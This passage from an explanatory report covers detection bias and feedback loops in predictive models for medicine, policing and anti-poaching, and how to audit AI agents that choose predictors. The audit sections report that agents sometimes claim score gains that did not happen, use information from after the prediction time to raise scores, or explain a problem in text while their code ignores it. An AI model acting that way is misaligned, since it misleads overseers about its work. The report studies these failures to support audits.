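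Across all patients, more testing had no significant effect on health. But in the highest of five risk groups, which held far less than a fifth of all patients, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were about a third less likely to die within a year than those who arrived on the lowest-testing ones, a difference of 2.6 percentage points. The researchers took deaths from national records, which don't depend on testing. They also ignored heart problems diagnosed in the first month, because patients who are in hospital for a test are more likely to get a diagnosis.

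The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. By one of the paper's measures, the highest-testing shifts tested 19.9% of the highest-risk patients and the lowest-testing shifts tested 16.8%. If that 3-point gap in testing had reduced deaths by 2.6 points, nearly every additional test would have saved a life. Another calculation in the paper suggests that shifts differed much more, with an average rate of 18.1% and a rate of 32.3% in the top quarter. That makes the effect easier to believe, but it is still large. Teams that tested more may also have been more attentive in other ways, although lower-risk patients did not benefit, which counts against that explanation.

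The patients in this comparison were not chosen for testing at random, and it provides no information about patients whom *no* shift would have tested. Mullainathan and Obermeyer say that the ideal would be to test some high-risk patients at random. But hospitals, courts and inspectorates already assign many cases by rota, so an overseer can often ask for a comparison between strict and lenient examiners with almost no extra work. The comparison works only if the rota, and not the difficulty of the case, determines which examiner gets each case.

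### Cost, rare outcomes and ethics

Random checks are expensive because most of the people examined are healthy. For a condition that affects one person in 10,000, a clinic would have to examine about 500,000 people to find 50 cases. A small check that finds no cases isn't very informative, because zero cases among 1,000 people is still compatible with a rate of about 0.3%, or 30 in 10,000.

Selecting people at unequal but known rates can reduce the number of examinations needed, as long as everyone has some chance of selection, including people the model rates as low-risk. Suppose a model places 1,000 of a hospital's 10,000 patients in a high-risk group. The hospital examines a random 500 of them and a random 900 of the other 9,000, and finds 25 cases in the first group and 9 in the second. Each case found represents two patients in the high-risk group or ten in the other group, so the hospital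 estimates 50 cases among the high-risk patients and 90 among the rest. The 90 is uncertain, since chance could easily have produced 5 or 14 cases instead of 9. But if the hospital had examined only the high-risk group, it would not have learned that most of its cases might be elsewhere.

The examination may be expensive and dangerous. Catheterisation costs tens of thousands of dollars and exposes the patient to radiation and to a risk of kidney failure, arterial damage and stroke. No hospital could justify performing it on randomly chosen patients. A hospital could instead offer a randomly chosen group a harmless first step, such as an electrocardiogram or a blood test, and follow up only the abnormal results. This would miss patients who have the condition but whose first test was normal. Examining a random sample of those with normal results would show how many were missed.

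A test that is safe in itself can still harm people by leading to unnecessary treatment. If Korean clinics had scanned the necks of randomly chosen people to correct their thyroid cancer records, they would have found many small tumours that would never have caused symptoms, and some of the people with these tumours would have had surgery. A hospital planning a random check needs to decide beforehand which findings it will act on, and tell people this when it asks for their consent.

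Tax audits and police searches are different because the people chosen can't refuse. A random audit takes up an honest taxpayer's time and causes them worry, though audits based on suspicion also fall on honest people, and tend to fall on the same kinds of people repeatedly. A random search of someone's home would be much harder to defend, however useful the data.

The lottery should normally add examinations, not remove them. Withholding a scan from a patient with clear symptoms to keep the sample random would risk that patient's life. A lottery is easier to justify among patients whom doctors disagree about testing, because some of them would have gone without the test anyway. Such a trial can't measure how common the disease is among people whom every doctor would send home, but it covers the patients for whom a model's advice is most likely to change the decision.

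## Check whether acting on the model changes where people look

A random check measures detection at one moment. Once people act on a model's predictions, they look in different places, which changes the detection probabilities. They find more where the predictions led them to look, so the new records seem to confirm the model.

Suppose a city has two districts, each with 100 drug offences a month, and every patrol finds five offences a month in the district it covers. The police have always had six patrols in district A and four in district B, so A has more offences on record. They buy a model that ranks districts by past records, and each month they move two more patrols to the top-ranked district.

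| Month | Patrols in A and B | Offences found in A and B | Share of recorded offences in the top-ranked district | Share of all offences there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 and 4 | 30 and 20 | 60% | 50% |
| 2 | 8 and 2 | 40 and 10 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 10 and 0 | 50 and 0 | 100% | 50% |

The model's accuracy on each month's new records rises from 60% to 100%, even though A never has more than half of the offences. The total number of offences found stays at 50 a month, so the department will see no sign of a problem in its statistics.

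The same thing can happen outside policing. A sepsis alert may prompt doctors to place the orders that the sepsis label depends on. Sharvit and Mandel's model of family history contains a similar loop, with doctors in the role of police patrols.

### Drug offences in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, studied what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used a predictive model for drug offences. They chose drugs because a national health survey asks people about drug use, which gives an estimate that doesn't depend on the police. They applied the survey to a simulated population resembling Oakland's residents and compared the result with police records from 2010.

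Estimated drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents are non-white and have low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as other areas.

Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, a large vendor of policing software, on the police records for every day of 2011. In this algorithm, each recorded crime temporarily raises the predicted rate in the same place. If police had followed its predictions, they would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was roughly equal.

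Up to this point, the simulated patrols had no effect on the records. To add the feedback loop, the researchers increased recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm would have sent police. The gap in predicted crime between the targeted places and the rest of the city then kept growing.

Critics objected that people don't always use drugs at home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* replies that most drug use is indoors, in homes or at parties and clubs, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession. Even if all the other incidents had happened in the two heavily policed areas, the gap for possession would still be around a hundredfold. National survey rates can't show whether a particular neighbourhood has unusually heavy drug use, but local differences that large are hard to believe.

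The evidence for the loop is weaker because the 20% was an assumption. The simulation shows what would happen if extra patrols found extra crimes, but it doesn't show that they do.

### How a small difference can attract every patrol

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out the mathematics of the loop for two districts and one police officer. Their model is an urn of coloured balls:

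1. The urn starts with red balls for crimes on record in district A and black balls for those in district B.
2. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching district.
3. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds a ball of that colour. If not, the urn stays the same.

The officer therefore visits each district in proportion to past finds. If the two districts have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols each receives depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, so the department has a one-in-five chance of ending up with at least 90% of its patrols in one district.

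Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If patrols were proportional to crime, B would get 11/21 of them, or about 52%. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share instead approaches 100%.

This happens because B has a slightly higher crime rate and also gets more visits as its balls accumulate, and these two advantages multiply. When half of the balls are black, the next new ball has a 52.4% chance of being black. The chance is 62.3% when 60% are black, and 90.8% when 90% are black. It is always a little higher than B's current share, so the share tends to rise until B has all the patrols.

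The proof is about the very long run. With rates this close and an evenly filled urn, the number of recorded crimes would have to grow more than a billionfold before B got 90% of the patrols. The loop works much faster when the rates differ more and the model discards old records. Ensign and colleagues also tried rates based on estimated drug use in two Oakland districts, 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. In simulations of 1,000 days, the busier district's share of patrols moved towards 100%, when it should have been 56.7%.

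### Count finds from heavily patrolled places for less

The correction adjusts for how often police visit each district. After a find, the department draws a second ball and records the find only if the two balls have different colours. A district that gets 90% of the patrols therefore has 90% of its finds discarded.

Suppose police spend 90 days in district A and 10 in district B, and find a crime on 10% of days in either place. They find nine crimes in A and one in B. The rule keeps a tenth of the crimes found in A and nine-tenths of those found in B, so each district adds 0.9 crimes to the records on average. If the crime rates differ, each district's records grow in proportion to its rate.

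Discarding most of the finds makes the predictions noisy. A department can instead keep every find and divide each district's count by its share of patrols. The nine finds in A then count as 9/0.9 = 10, and the one in B as 1/0.1 = 10.

Both versions change only the data that go into the model, so a police department can use them even if the vendor keeps its software secret. When Ensign and colleagues applied the correction to a simulation of PredPol's algorithm, its predictions fluctuated around the correct shares. Without the correction, they varied widely from run to run and didn't settle on those shares.

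The correction doesn't work for a district that gets no patrols, because there are no finds to count there. It also assumes that an hour of patrolling reveals the same share of crimes everywhere. If people use drugs on the street in A and indoors in B, A will still appear to have more drug crime after the correction.

### Crimes that the public reports

*Reported* crimes come from the public, so a victim can report a burglary regardless of where the police are, but *discovered* crimes enter the records only if an officer is there to find them. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses make about 80% of crime reports, and police on the scene make about 6%.

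Ensign and colleagues extended the urn to include reported crimes, assuming that people report crimes at the true rate in both districts. Their formula gives these results for the districts with rates of 10% and 11%:

| Weight on reported crimes | Long-run share of patrols in B |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 10% | 62% |
| 50% | 54% |
| 100% | 52% (the correct share) |

When the districts are this similar, even a few accurate reports prevent most of the runaway effect. The error is larger when crime rates differ more. An overseer should therefore ask what share of the records comes from the public. That share is likely to be small for drug offences.

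People report crimes more often in some districts than in others. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) used a survey of about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia. Victims had reported between 13% and 33% of crimes to the police, depending on the district. The researchers simulated six years of crime with these reporting rates, trained a model similar to PredPol's only on the reported crimes, and had it pick 50 "hot spots" a day, each a square kilometre.

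The district of Usaquén had the highest share of residents who had been victims of crime (18%) and the lowest reporting rate (13%). The model picked only 20.4% as many hot spots there as it should have. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28% of crimes, it picked 126.1% as many as it should have. A simple moving average gave similar results, so a different algorithm wouldn't have solved the problem. Patrols had no effect on the simulated records, so a feedback loop didn't cause the problem either.

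Dividing each district's predictions by its reporting rate brought the number of predicted hot spots closer to the true number, but the model still often picked the wrong squares. At a reporting rate of 13%, each report represents almost eight crimes, so a few reports that happen to come from the same square can make that square look dangerous. Correcting this error would require surveying every small area.

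The direction of the error is also hard to guess. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims reported 44% of assaults where both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other combinations. Neighbourhood poverty was not consistently associated with reporting. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing an area's pattern of reports with the patterns in similar areas. This can show an overseer where to investigate, but according to the paper, an unusual pattern isn't an estimate of missing crime.

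### What happened when police used predictions

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 small areas to patrol, chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst. The choice between the two was random, and the officers didn't know which had picked the areas.

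Each ethnic group's share of arrests didn't differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Officers made about twice as many arrests in the algorithm's areas as in the analysts', but more crimes were also recorded there. Arrests per recorded crime were similar in two divisions, but in the third they were lower in the algorithm's areas (8.5% compared with 14.9%).

This is good evidence that switching from analysts to the algorithm didn't quickly change who was arrested, but much weaker evidence about feedback. The algorithm used reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, for which the loop should be weak. Algorithm days and analyst days also alternated within the same divisions, so any distortion that built up in the records would have affected both. If analysts and the algorithm both sent too many patrols to the same neighbourhoods, the comparison wouldn't show it.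 Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether arrests were already biased, and that "pessimism may be warranted" if a model uses arrests or crimes that police have discretion over.

Patrols can also prevent crimes, which pushes the records in the opposite direction. In *Algorithmic Policing*, Jabri (2023) studied a large US jurisdiction that used PredPol. In November 2019, the jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes behind its predictions, which changed the areas on officers' maps. The software kept calculating the old areas in the background, so Jabri could compare areas on the maps with similar areas that had been dropped. Being on the map reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 areas. Jabri found weaker evidence that recorded traffic incidents increased, and that the increase led to more arrests of Black people.

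Whether patrols raise or lower recorded crime depends on the type of crime. If patrols mostly reveal traffic offences, the records grow and attract more patrols. If they mostly prevent burglaries, the records shrink and the model directs police elsewhere, even though the burglars may return when the patrols leave. A model trained on those records would underestimate the risk of burglary because the patrols had reduced it, just as Caruana's model underestimated the risk for pneumonia patients with asthma because their treatment had reduced it.

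A predictive model should usually be compared with whatever the police would do without it. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 days of policing in Baltimore under eight sets of conditions, comparing PredPol's algorithm with ordinary hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes were densest. Both produced feedback loops. On average over the 300 days, PredPol's algorithm detected the largest share of crimes in seven of the eight cases, but by the last day, a hot-spot map using a year or more of records was ahead in six. Unlike the Oakland simulation, some of the Baltimore simulations sent too many police to white neighbourhoods.

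Semsar and colleagues conclude that predictive policing was fairer at first but that its bias grew faster. The second finding depends on how bias is measured: in five of the eight cases, the gap in average police presence between Black and white neighbourhoods changed fastest under a hot-spot map that used only the last month's records. The simulation also treats Baltimore's police records as a complete list of crimes, so it can show how new distortions develop but not how distorted the records already were.

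### Patrols that record their own effort

Park rangers looking for poachers face the same problem, but they often record how far they walk. Xu, Gholami and colleagues used such records from two parks in Uganda and one in Cambodia in *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019). They divided each park into one-kilometre squares and noted how far rangers had patrolled in each square and whether they had found signs of poaching, such as snares.

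A snare is proof of poaching however briefly the rangers looked, but finding nothing on a 200-metre walk is only weak evidence that there was no poaching. The researchers therefore combined up to 20 models. Each used all the finds but ignored "nothing found" records from squares where rangers had patrolled less than a minimum distance. This minimum differed between models. Combining them raised the AUC by an average of 0.10. The combined model also predicts the chance of a find for a given patrol distance, so planners can compare squares at the same distance.

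A model with a better AUC on patrol records may still fail to find poaching where rangers rarely go. Xu and colleagues tested whether the model could find it there by sending rangers to seldom-patrolled areas without telling them which areas the model rated as high-risk. The table gives results from three of the four trials, with the last column calculated from the published counts.

| Trial and predicted risk | Distance patrolled per square | Squares with a find | Squares with a find per 100 km |
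|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, first: high | 4.0 km | 6 of 18 (33%) | 8.4 |
| Medium | 1.5 km | 5 of 21 (24%) | 15.7 |
| Low | 1.3 km | 2 of 10 (20%) | 15.9 |
| Uganda, second: high | 5.5 km | 17 of 36 (47%) | 8.6 |
| Medium | 2.5 km | 7 of 34 (21%) | 8.4 |
| Low | 3.5 km | 1 of 13 (8%) | 2.2 |
| Cambodia, first: high | 2.5 km | 14 of 42 (33%) | 13.5 |
| Medium | 2.8 km | 5 of 40 (13%) | 4.5 |
| Low | 2.3 km | 0 of 36 (0%) | 0 |

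Xu and colleagues judged the model by the share of squares with a find, which was highest in the high-risk group every time. But the Ugandan rangers also walked furthest in high-risk squares, perhaps because they had similar hunches about where to look. Dividing the number of squares with a find by the kilometres walked reverses the result of the first Ugandan trial. That measure is unfair to the model, since a square counts only once however many snares it contains, so the Ugandan results are hard to interpret. In Cambodia, rangers put similar effort into all three risk groups, and both measures clearly favour the model.

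The researchers suggest that rangers could safely spend less time in low-risk areas. Even with no finds in 36 squares, the true share of squares with detectable poaching could be almost 10%. If rangers stopped visiting altogether, they would also have no way to notice poachers moving in.

*Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) describes plans for pilots in Uganda and Nigeria that would avoid the problem with the earlier Ugandan trials. Rangers again wouldn't see the risk ratings, but managers would keep patrol effort similar across the groups and count the snares found per kilometre.

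### Monitor the model after launch

Monitoring should start before anyone acts on the predictions. If the model first runs silently, as the updated sepsis model did in one of its tests, the developer can see how well it predicts records it hasn't influenced. It also helps to keep calculating predictions from an older version that nobody uses, since these made Jabri's comparison possible.

Once the model is in use, staff should log every search, including those that find nothing. Each entry should give the place, the time spent or distance covered, the method, and whether the search was prompted by the model, a routine schedule, a complaint or a lottery. Without the reason for the search, nobody can later separate finds the model prompted from those that would have happened anyway. The method matters because it affects what searchers find. The Cambodian rangers, for example, travelled by motorbike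 and could easily miss snares that someone on foot would see. Staff should also keep reported and discovered cases in separate columns, because the correction for patrol effort applies only to discovered cases.

Some patrols should go to places chosen at random from the whole area. This keeps every district's share of patrols above zero and gives the developer data collected independently of the model's predictions.

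The department can then compare offences found per hour. Suppose that before the model's launch, police spent 200 hours a month in the areas the model now recommends and found 40 offences. Afterwards, they spend 400 hours a month there and find 80. Recorded offences have doubled, but the rate is still 0.2 per hour. If patrols in randomly chosen places find 10 offences in 50 hours, also 0.2 per hour, the model is choosing places no better than chance.

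Finds per hour can fall because patrols have deterred offenders, or because officers are covering the same streets so often that little is left to find. A fall in reports from the public over the same period would make deterrence more likely. Comparing places that had similar amounts of patrolling also helps, because officers usually find less in their tenth hour on a street than in their first.

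A small lottery takes time to produce a clear result. Ten finds in 50 hours are consistent with a true rate from about 0.1 to 0.37 per hour, so one month's figures aren't enough to distinguish a useless model from one that nearly doubles the rate of finds. After a year at the same pace, the range would narrow to about 0.16 to 0.24.

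## Audit an AI agent that chooses the predictors

An overseer can spot a bad predictor in a log of patrols or inspections only after people have acted on it, and would rather catch it when the variable is proposed. AI agents increasingly propose the variables. An agent can try dozens in a few hours, and its final report may include only the ones it kept.

Burghardt, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FAMOSE*, describe how one such agent, built at Amazon, works:

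1. The agent reads the data dictionary, which gives the name, type and meaning of each column.
2. It proposes a new variable, such as the ratio of two columns, and writes code to compute it.
3. A tool fits the model with and without the new variable and compares the two scores on held-out records.
4. If the score rises by less than 1%, the agent revises its idea and tries again, for up to ten steps.
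5. A separate program rescores all the candidates and keeps the best one that helps. The agent then starts a new round, for up to 20 rounds.
6. A standard statistical method picks the final set and drops variables that repeat each other.

The rescoring in step 5 is there because the language model sometimes reports an improvement that didn't happen.

The agent can discover real structure this way. In one task, it had to predict which way a balance would tip. It first tried the difference between the weights and later multiplied each weight by the length of its arm, which gives the right answer every time.

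Other agents differ in the details; the one in *KnowFeat* (2026) has a checker that accepts or rejects each variable and gives reasons. But the validation score is central to all of them. *LATTEArena* (2026) defines the approach as a language model using validation feedback to propose variables. Few agents have any other safeguard; over 90% of the 45 surveyed in *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) lacked explicit trust and safety mechanisms.

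### The score favours whatever predicts the record

Held-out records have the same gaps as the training records, so a variable that predicts only who gets a diagnosis also raises the score on them. FAMOSE hides the outcome column from the agent's code to prevent cheating, but that doesn't remove a variable such as the number of clinic visits.

In the hypothetical clinic that misses cases, the agent could even choose a useless variable over an excellent one. Suppose the clinic sends every patient a questionnaire, and one symptom on it affects all 250 ill patients who rarely visit and nobody else.

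| Variable | AUC on the clinic's records | AUC for the illness itself |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent or rare visitor | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| The symptom | 0.59 | 0.75 |

Everyone with the symptom has the disease, but doctors have diagnosed only 50 of these 250 people. In the records, the other 200 appear to have the symptom without the disease, so the agent would choose visits first. It would probably add the symptom in a later round, but a reader of its ranking would conclude that visits matter more.

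### LeakBench: information from after the prediction time

*LeakBench* (Bao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make the related mistake of using information that nobody would have at the prediction time. The task was to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. Length of stay, for example, helps predict this, but nobody knows it until the patient has left or died.

| Data set | Admissions | Died | Prediction time | Invalid later information |
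|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated hospitals | Generated by code | About 8% | Admission | Complications that arose in hospital, procedures, length of stay |
| MIMIC-IV, one US hospital | 430,731 | 2.0% | 24 hours after admission | Later laboratory results, procedures, length of stay |
| Records from 12 Chinese hospitals | 1,793,961 | 0.52% | Admission | Diagnoses not present on admission, procedures, length of stay |

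The researchers gave agents the simulated data under up to four conditions. In condition A, they asked for the highest possible AUC and didn't specify a prediction time. In B, they added that the model had to predict at admission and use only information available by then. In C, they also warned that a checker would audit the result. In D, the checker gave feedback and the agent could revise its choice. The table shows how many of ten runs used invalid later information.

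| Condition | DeepSeek V3 (August) | GPT-4o (August) | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash (September) | GPT-6-astra (September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: no prediction time | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| B: prediction time stated | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C: warning added | 5 | 0 | Not run | Not run |
| D: feedback from the checker | 0 | 0 | Not run | Not run |

The researchers also tried Claude Fable 5.1 through a chat interface, with three runs each of A and B. It never used the invalid information. It confirmed that the later variables raised the AUC, then left them out because they wouldn't be available at admission.

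The agents in condition A weren't disobeying any instruction. If nobody specifies a prediction time, no variable is too late to use, and length of stay would be a legitimate input for a model that runs at discharge. Bao and colleagues therefore attribute these results to a badly specified objective and make no claim about the agents' intentions. A simple program with no language model, which adds whichever variable raises the score most, also chose the invalid variables in all ten runs.

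One sentence about the prediction time was enough for the two September agents, so an overseer should make sure every request includes it. But ten clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 31%, and three clean runs with one of up to 71%. The August results are harder to check because no full logs survive. The researchers also changed the procedure for DeepSeek between two September batches. In the earlier batch, the agent had five steps instead of eight, and seven of its ten condition A runs produced no readable answer.

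### Why the usual score hardly changed

On MIMIC-IV, the invalid information raised the AUROC (another name for the AUC) by only 0.07 but the AUPRC by 0.38. The AUPRC, or "area under the precision-recall curve", is the share of flagged patients who die, averaged over cut-offs that catch anything from a few deaths to all of them. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores about the death rate, which is 0.02 here.

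The two measures diverge because deaths are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die, and a model flags 1,000 patients, including 160 of those who die. Suppose also that adding length of stay cuts the false alarms from 840 to 160, while the model still flags 160 of the patients who die. The share of survivors wrongly flagged falls from 8.6% to 1.6%, while the share of flagged patients who die rises from 16% to 50%.

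An overseer who sees the AUROC rise by 0.07 may well think the agent has found a good predictor. A sudden jump in the AUPRC is easier to notice, so asking for both is useful. But telling the agent to maximise the AUPRC instead wouldn't help. When Bao and colleagues had the simple selection program do this, it still chose every invalid variable in all ten runs.

To protect patients' data, the researchers used only local programs and smaller local models on real records, so the MIMIC-IV figures don't come from GPT-6-astra or the other commercial models.

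### Check where a variable came from, not what it is called

LeakBench checks each variable's *provenance*, or documented origin, to catch information that only becomes available after the prediction time. Each original column is labeled by whether its value is available by then. A variable that the agent makes by combining columns counts as available only if all of its sources are, and it fails automatically if it has no declared sources. The checker also refits the model without the invalid variables to show how much of its performance depended on them.

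To test this, the researchers renamed the columns with meaningless codes or misleading names. Length of stay, for example, became "severity_index". A filter that looked for forbidden names caught the problem in all ten runs with the original names but in none after the renaming. The provenance check caught it every time. The filter also missed a late variable hidden inside a "composite_risk" score, which the provenance check caught.

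Clear names may still help the agent. A small local model used invalid information in three of five runs with the original names, and in all five readable runs when cryptic codes replaced them. The sample is very small, but the result is a reason to give an agent a data dictionary instead of codes alone.

In the simulated task, a simple program fixed the problem by dropping the flagged variables and refitting the model. An overseer who wants the agent to fix its own work has to give it informative feedback. In another small experiment, telling a local model only that it had failed didn't help in any of three runs, while stating the rule about prediction time worked in all three.

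The check relies on the agent to declare its sources truthfully, a weakness that matters for any audit of this kind. The researchers submitted a false declaration that named only valid sources, and it passed. They also acknowledge that no independent experts have yet evaluated the audit's rules or its labels for the real data.

An overseer should use the code that ran to trace where each variable came from, and keep the log of the run. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) used a language model to look for flaws in research by AI systems. The model classified 51% of cases correctly when given only the final paper, which is little better than guessing, and 74% when also given the logs and code.

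The log also records what the agent tried and dropped. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), agents assigned opposing beliefs analysed the same data. Each agent tried 100 analyses and reported one, and the two sides tended to reach different, often opposite, conclusions. Yet 86% of the reports passed a review for major errors. An agent that chooses predictors could try the visit count, drop it and settle on sinusitis codes that carry the same information. The final list would look medical, and only the log would show that the visit count had worked just as well.

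### Past decisions that changed the outcome

A variable that is available when the prediction is made can still mislead if past decisions altered the outcome, as intensive care did for pneumonia patients with asthma. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (Zhang and Coston, 2026) tests whether language models account for this when they write prediction code.

In the child-welfare task, hotline workers decide which calls to investigate. They need to know how likely a child is to be the subject of another call within six months *if nobody investigates*. But for many children in the records, someone did investigate, and the services that followed may have reduced their risk.

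Some invented numbers show how this misleads a model. In one group of children, 50% would be reported again without an investigation and 15% with one, and workers investigate 90% of them. In a safer group, the figures are 20% and 5%, and workers investigate only 10%. The recorded rate of new reports is 18.5% in both groups, so a model trained on all the records would rate them as equally at risk. Training only on children who weren't investigated gives the correct rates without an investigation, 50% and 20%. This works if, among children with the same recorded facts, workers' decisions to investigate were unrelated to any other differences in the children's risk.

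Zhang and Coston gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic this task and two others: predicting patients' health costs without a care programme, and predicting jobseekers' earnings without training. Each prompt had seven versions with different amounts of guidance, and each model answered each version 30 times. The table shows how often the code used a suitable method under three of the versions.

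| Guidance in the prompt | Models | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Older | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| None | Newer | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Description of the setting | Older | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Description of the setting | Newer | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | Older | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| Target, assumption and method | Newer | 100% | 100% | 100% |

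The newer models can clearly handle the problem, but they often don't unless the prompt raises it. The description of the setting nearly gave the answer away by mentioning that an investigation might protect the child and so affect later outcomes. But the prompt without guidance called only for a model of repeat referrals, so code that predicted them under existing practice did meet the literal request. The high employment score may reflect training, because the data come from a study that textbooks and papers on causal inference often use.

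In 57% of the newer models' unprompted child-welfare responses (86 of 150), the model named the problem in its text but didn't address it in its code. GPT-6 Astra named the problem in 28 of 30 responses but used a suitable method in none of the 30. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote suitable code in 24 of 30.

Most of these mismatched responses were not deceptive, since the text in 63 of the 86 warned that the predictions didn't show the risk without an investigation. Still, someone who skims a knowledgeable explanation may assume that the code follows it, and analysts tend to go along with an agent's choices anyway. The reviewer should check in the code which records the model trains on and which column it predicts.

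An agent can also write correct code without telling the user what the method assumes. When the prompt told the newer models to train only on people without the intervention, they always did, but only 21% of the responses named an assumption the method needs.

The study examined single responses and did not run the code in them. It did not test agents that try variables and see the scores. Another language model graded the responses, although on the main measure it agreed with a human on 104 of the 105 checked responses from newer models.

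### A visit count can pass both tests

Neither study tested for detection bias. A count of earlier clinic visits is known when the prediction is made, so LeakBench's provenance check would accept it even if the count measured only how closely doctors had examined the patient. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their check covers neither errors in how the outcome is defined nor confounding among predictors that are available in time.

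The child-welfare task has a similar variable, the number of earlier referrals, which its data dictionary lists as a predictor. The outcome is another referral, and both depend on someone calling the hotline. If the teachers at one school report every bruise, their pupils will have more earlier referrals and more later ones, whether or not those pupils are in more danger.

A model could train on the right children, use only facts from before the call, get full marks from Zhang and Coston, and still rank children partly by how closely adults watch them. Earlier referrals may reflect real danger as well as closer watching, and the data dictionary doesn't show which matters more. Zhang and Coston leave errors from imperfect outcomes like this one to future work.

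### Add a field for the act of looking

The remedy proposed here is a second provenance field that would record why each value was collected, alongside the time it became available. Staff can copy most of the entries from the recording table, and six categories are enough: routine collection from everyone, random selection, a person coming forward, someone's suspicion, follow-up to an earlier finding, and unknown.

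The recorded outcome needs an entry too, because the risk of detection bias is highest when a predictor and the outcome depend on the same act. For a model that predicts stroke diagnoses, which exist because a patient came in and a doctor ordered a scan, the audit might look like this:

| Variable | Available in time? | Act of looking | Auditor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Yes | Registration of every patient | Accept |
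| Earlier clinic visits | Yes | Patient came in | Test for detection bias |
| Colon cancer screening | Yes | Patient came in | Test for detection bias |
| Previous stroke | Yes | Patient came in, doctor ordered a scan | Test for detection bias |
| Drug given after the stroke | No | Doctor treated the diagnosed stroke | Remove |

LeakBench's rule for combined variables works here with a small change. A variable that an agent builds from several columns should be labeled with every act that produced the data in those columns. An "engagement score" made from age, vaccinations and screenings would then be labeled "patient came in", whatever the agent called it.

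The two fields call for different responses. Late information is useless in practice, so a program can delete it. A predictor that shares its act of looking with the outcome should prompt the developer to run the tests for detection bias, such as refitting the model with a hard outcome. Deleting every such match automatically would do harm, because some of these predictors, such as a previous stroke, are also genuine risk factors.

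In a hospital, the field may flag almost every variable, since almost everything in a medical record exists because a patient came in. The field is still useful for sorting variables into groups that an auditor can remove together. For example, one group could contain the visit count and the screenings and sinus infections that can serve as proxies for it.

*Observed, Curated, Reused* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) shows what an auditor can learn by removing a group of entries with a common origin. The researchers tested programs that diagnose rare diseases by comparing a patient's symptoms with a reference profile of each disease. Each entry in a profile cites its source, often a published report about a single patient. Some of the test patients came from those same reports, and the citations let the researchers remove only the entries that cited the test patient's own report.

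Measuring how much the programs depend on the reports required the citations. For the main program, the average score fell from 0.84 to 0.05 after the removal, on a scale where 1 means that the correct disease always came first. The removal also deleted facts that other reports supported, so the drop probably somewhat overstates the programs' dependence on the reports.

The field should also cover empty cells, with one code for "nobody looked" and another for "looked and found nothing". Ahmed and colleagues warn that this distinction can disappear as records are transferred to publications and databases. An agent that replaces both codes with a zero should fail the audit.

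Knowing clinicians' testing patterns doesn't by itself correct a model. When Ahmed and colleagues adjusted one program's scores for those patterns in 230 cases, the result was slightly worse (0.050, compared with 0.066 without the adjustment).

Staff should complete the field before the agent starts, and the agent shouldn't be able to edit it. A data dictionary usually gives a column's meaning but not the reason anyone collected it, so the agent would have to guess.

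### Test the agent with a planted variable

No published test appears to check whether AI agents recognise detection bias when they choose predictors, though some tests come close. In *CausalGame* (2026), agents see data only from drones that survived, and have to work out through experiments how the absence of the others distorts the data. This is a selection problem, like having data only from tested patients.

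Jia, Remond-Tiedrez and colleagues (2026), in *SleuthBench*, planted patterns in public data sets and asked six models about them directly. The models correctly answered 83.8% of questions about data quality, such as which column marked corrupted values, but only 41.9% of questions about how variables affect the outcome. Giving them ready-made statistical summaries raised the second figure to 68.0%. But these summaries come from the same data file, so they can't distinguish the two hypothetical clinics, whose files were identical.

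An overseer can build a test from existing records:

1. Make a copy of the data and divide the patients into two halves by lot.
2. Add a column that marks one half, and describe it in the data dictionary as "receives reminders to book check-ups".
3. In the other half, erase a random 50% of the diagnoses, along with the prescriptions and follow-up visits that would give them away.
4. Ask the agent to recommend predictors of the disease.

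The new column has no connection with the disease, but the patients marked in it now have twice as many recorded cases. An agent that chooses predictors by score will recommend the column. A better agent would point out that reminders could lead to more diagnoses, and ask for an outcome that doesn't depend on check-ups.

Some agents might pass by objecting to every predictor, so the test needs a comparison. The overseer can run it again with the same numbers but describe the column as "carries a gene variant, tested in everyone at birth". The agent now has good reason to recommend the column. If it gives the same advice both times, it isn't considering how the data were collected.

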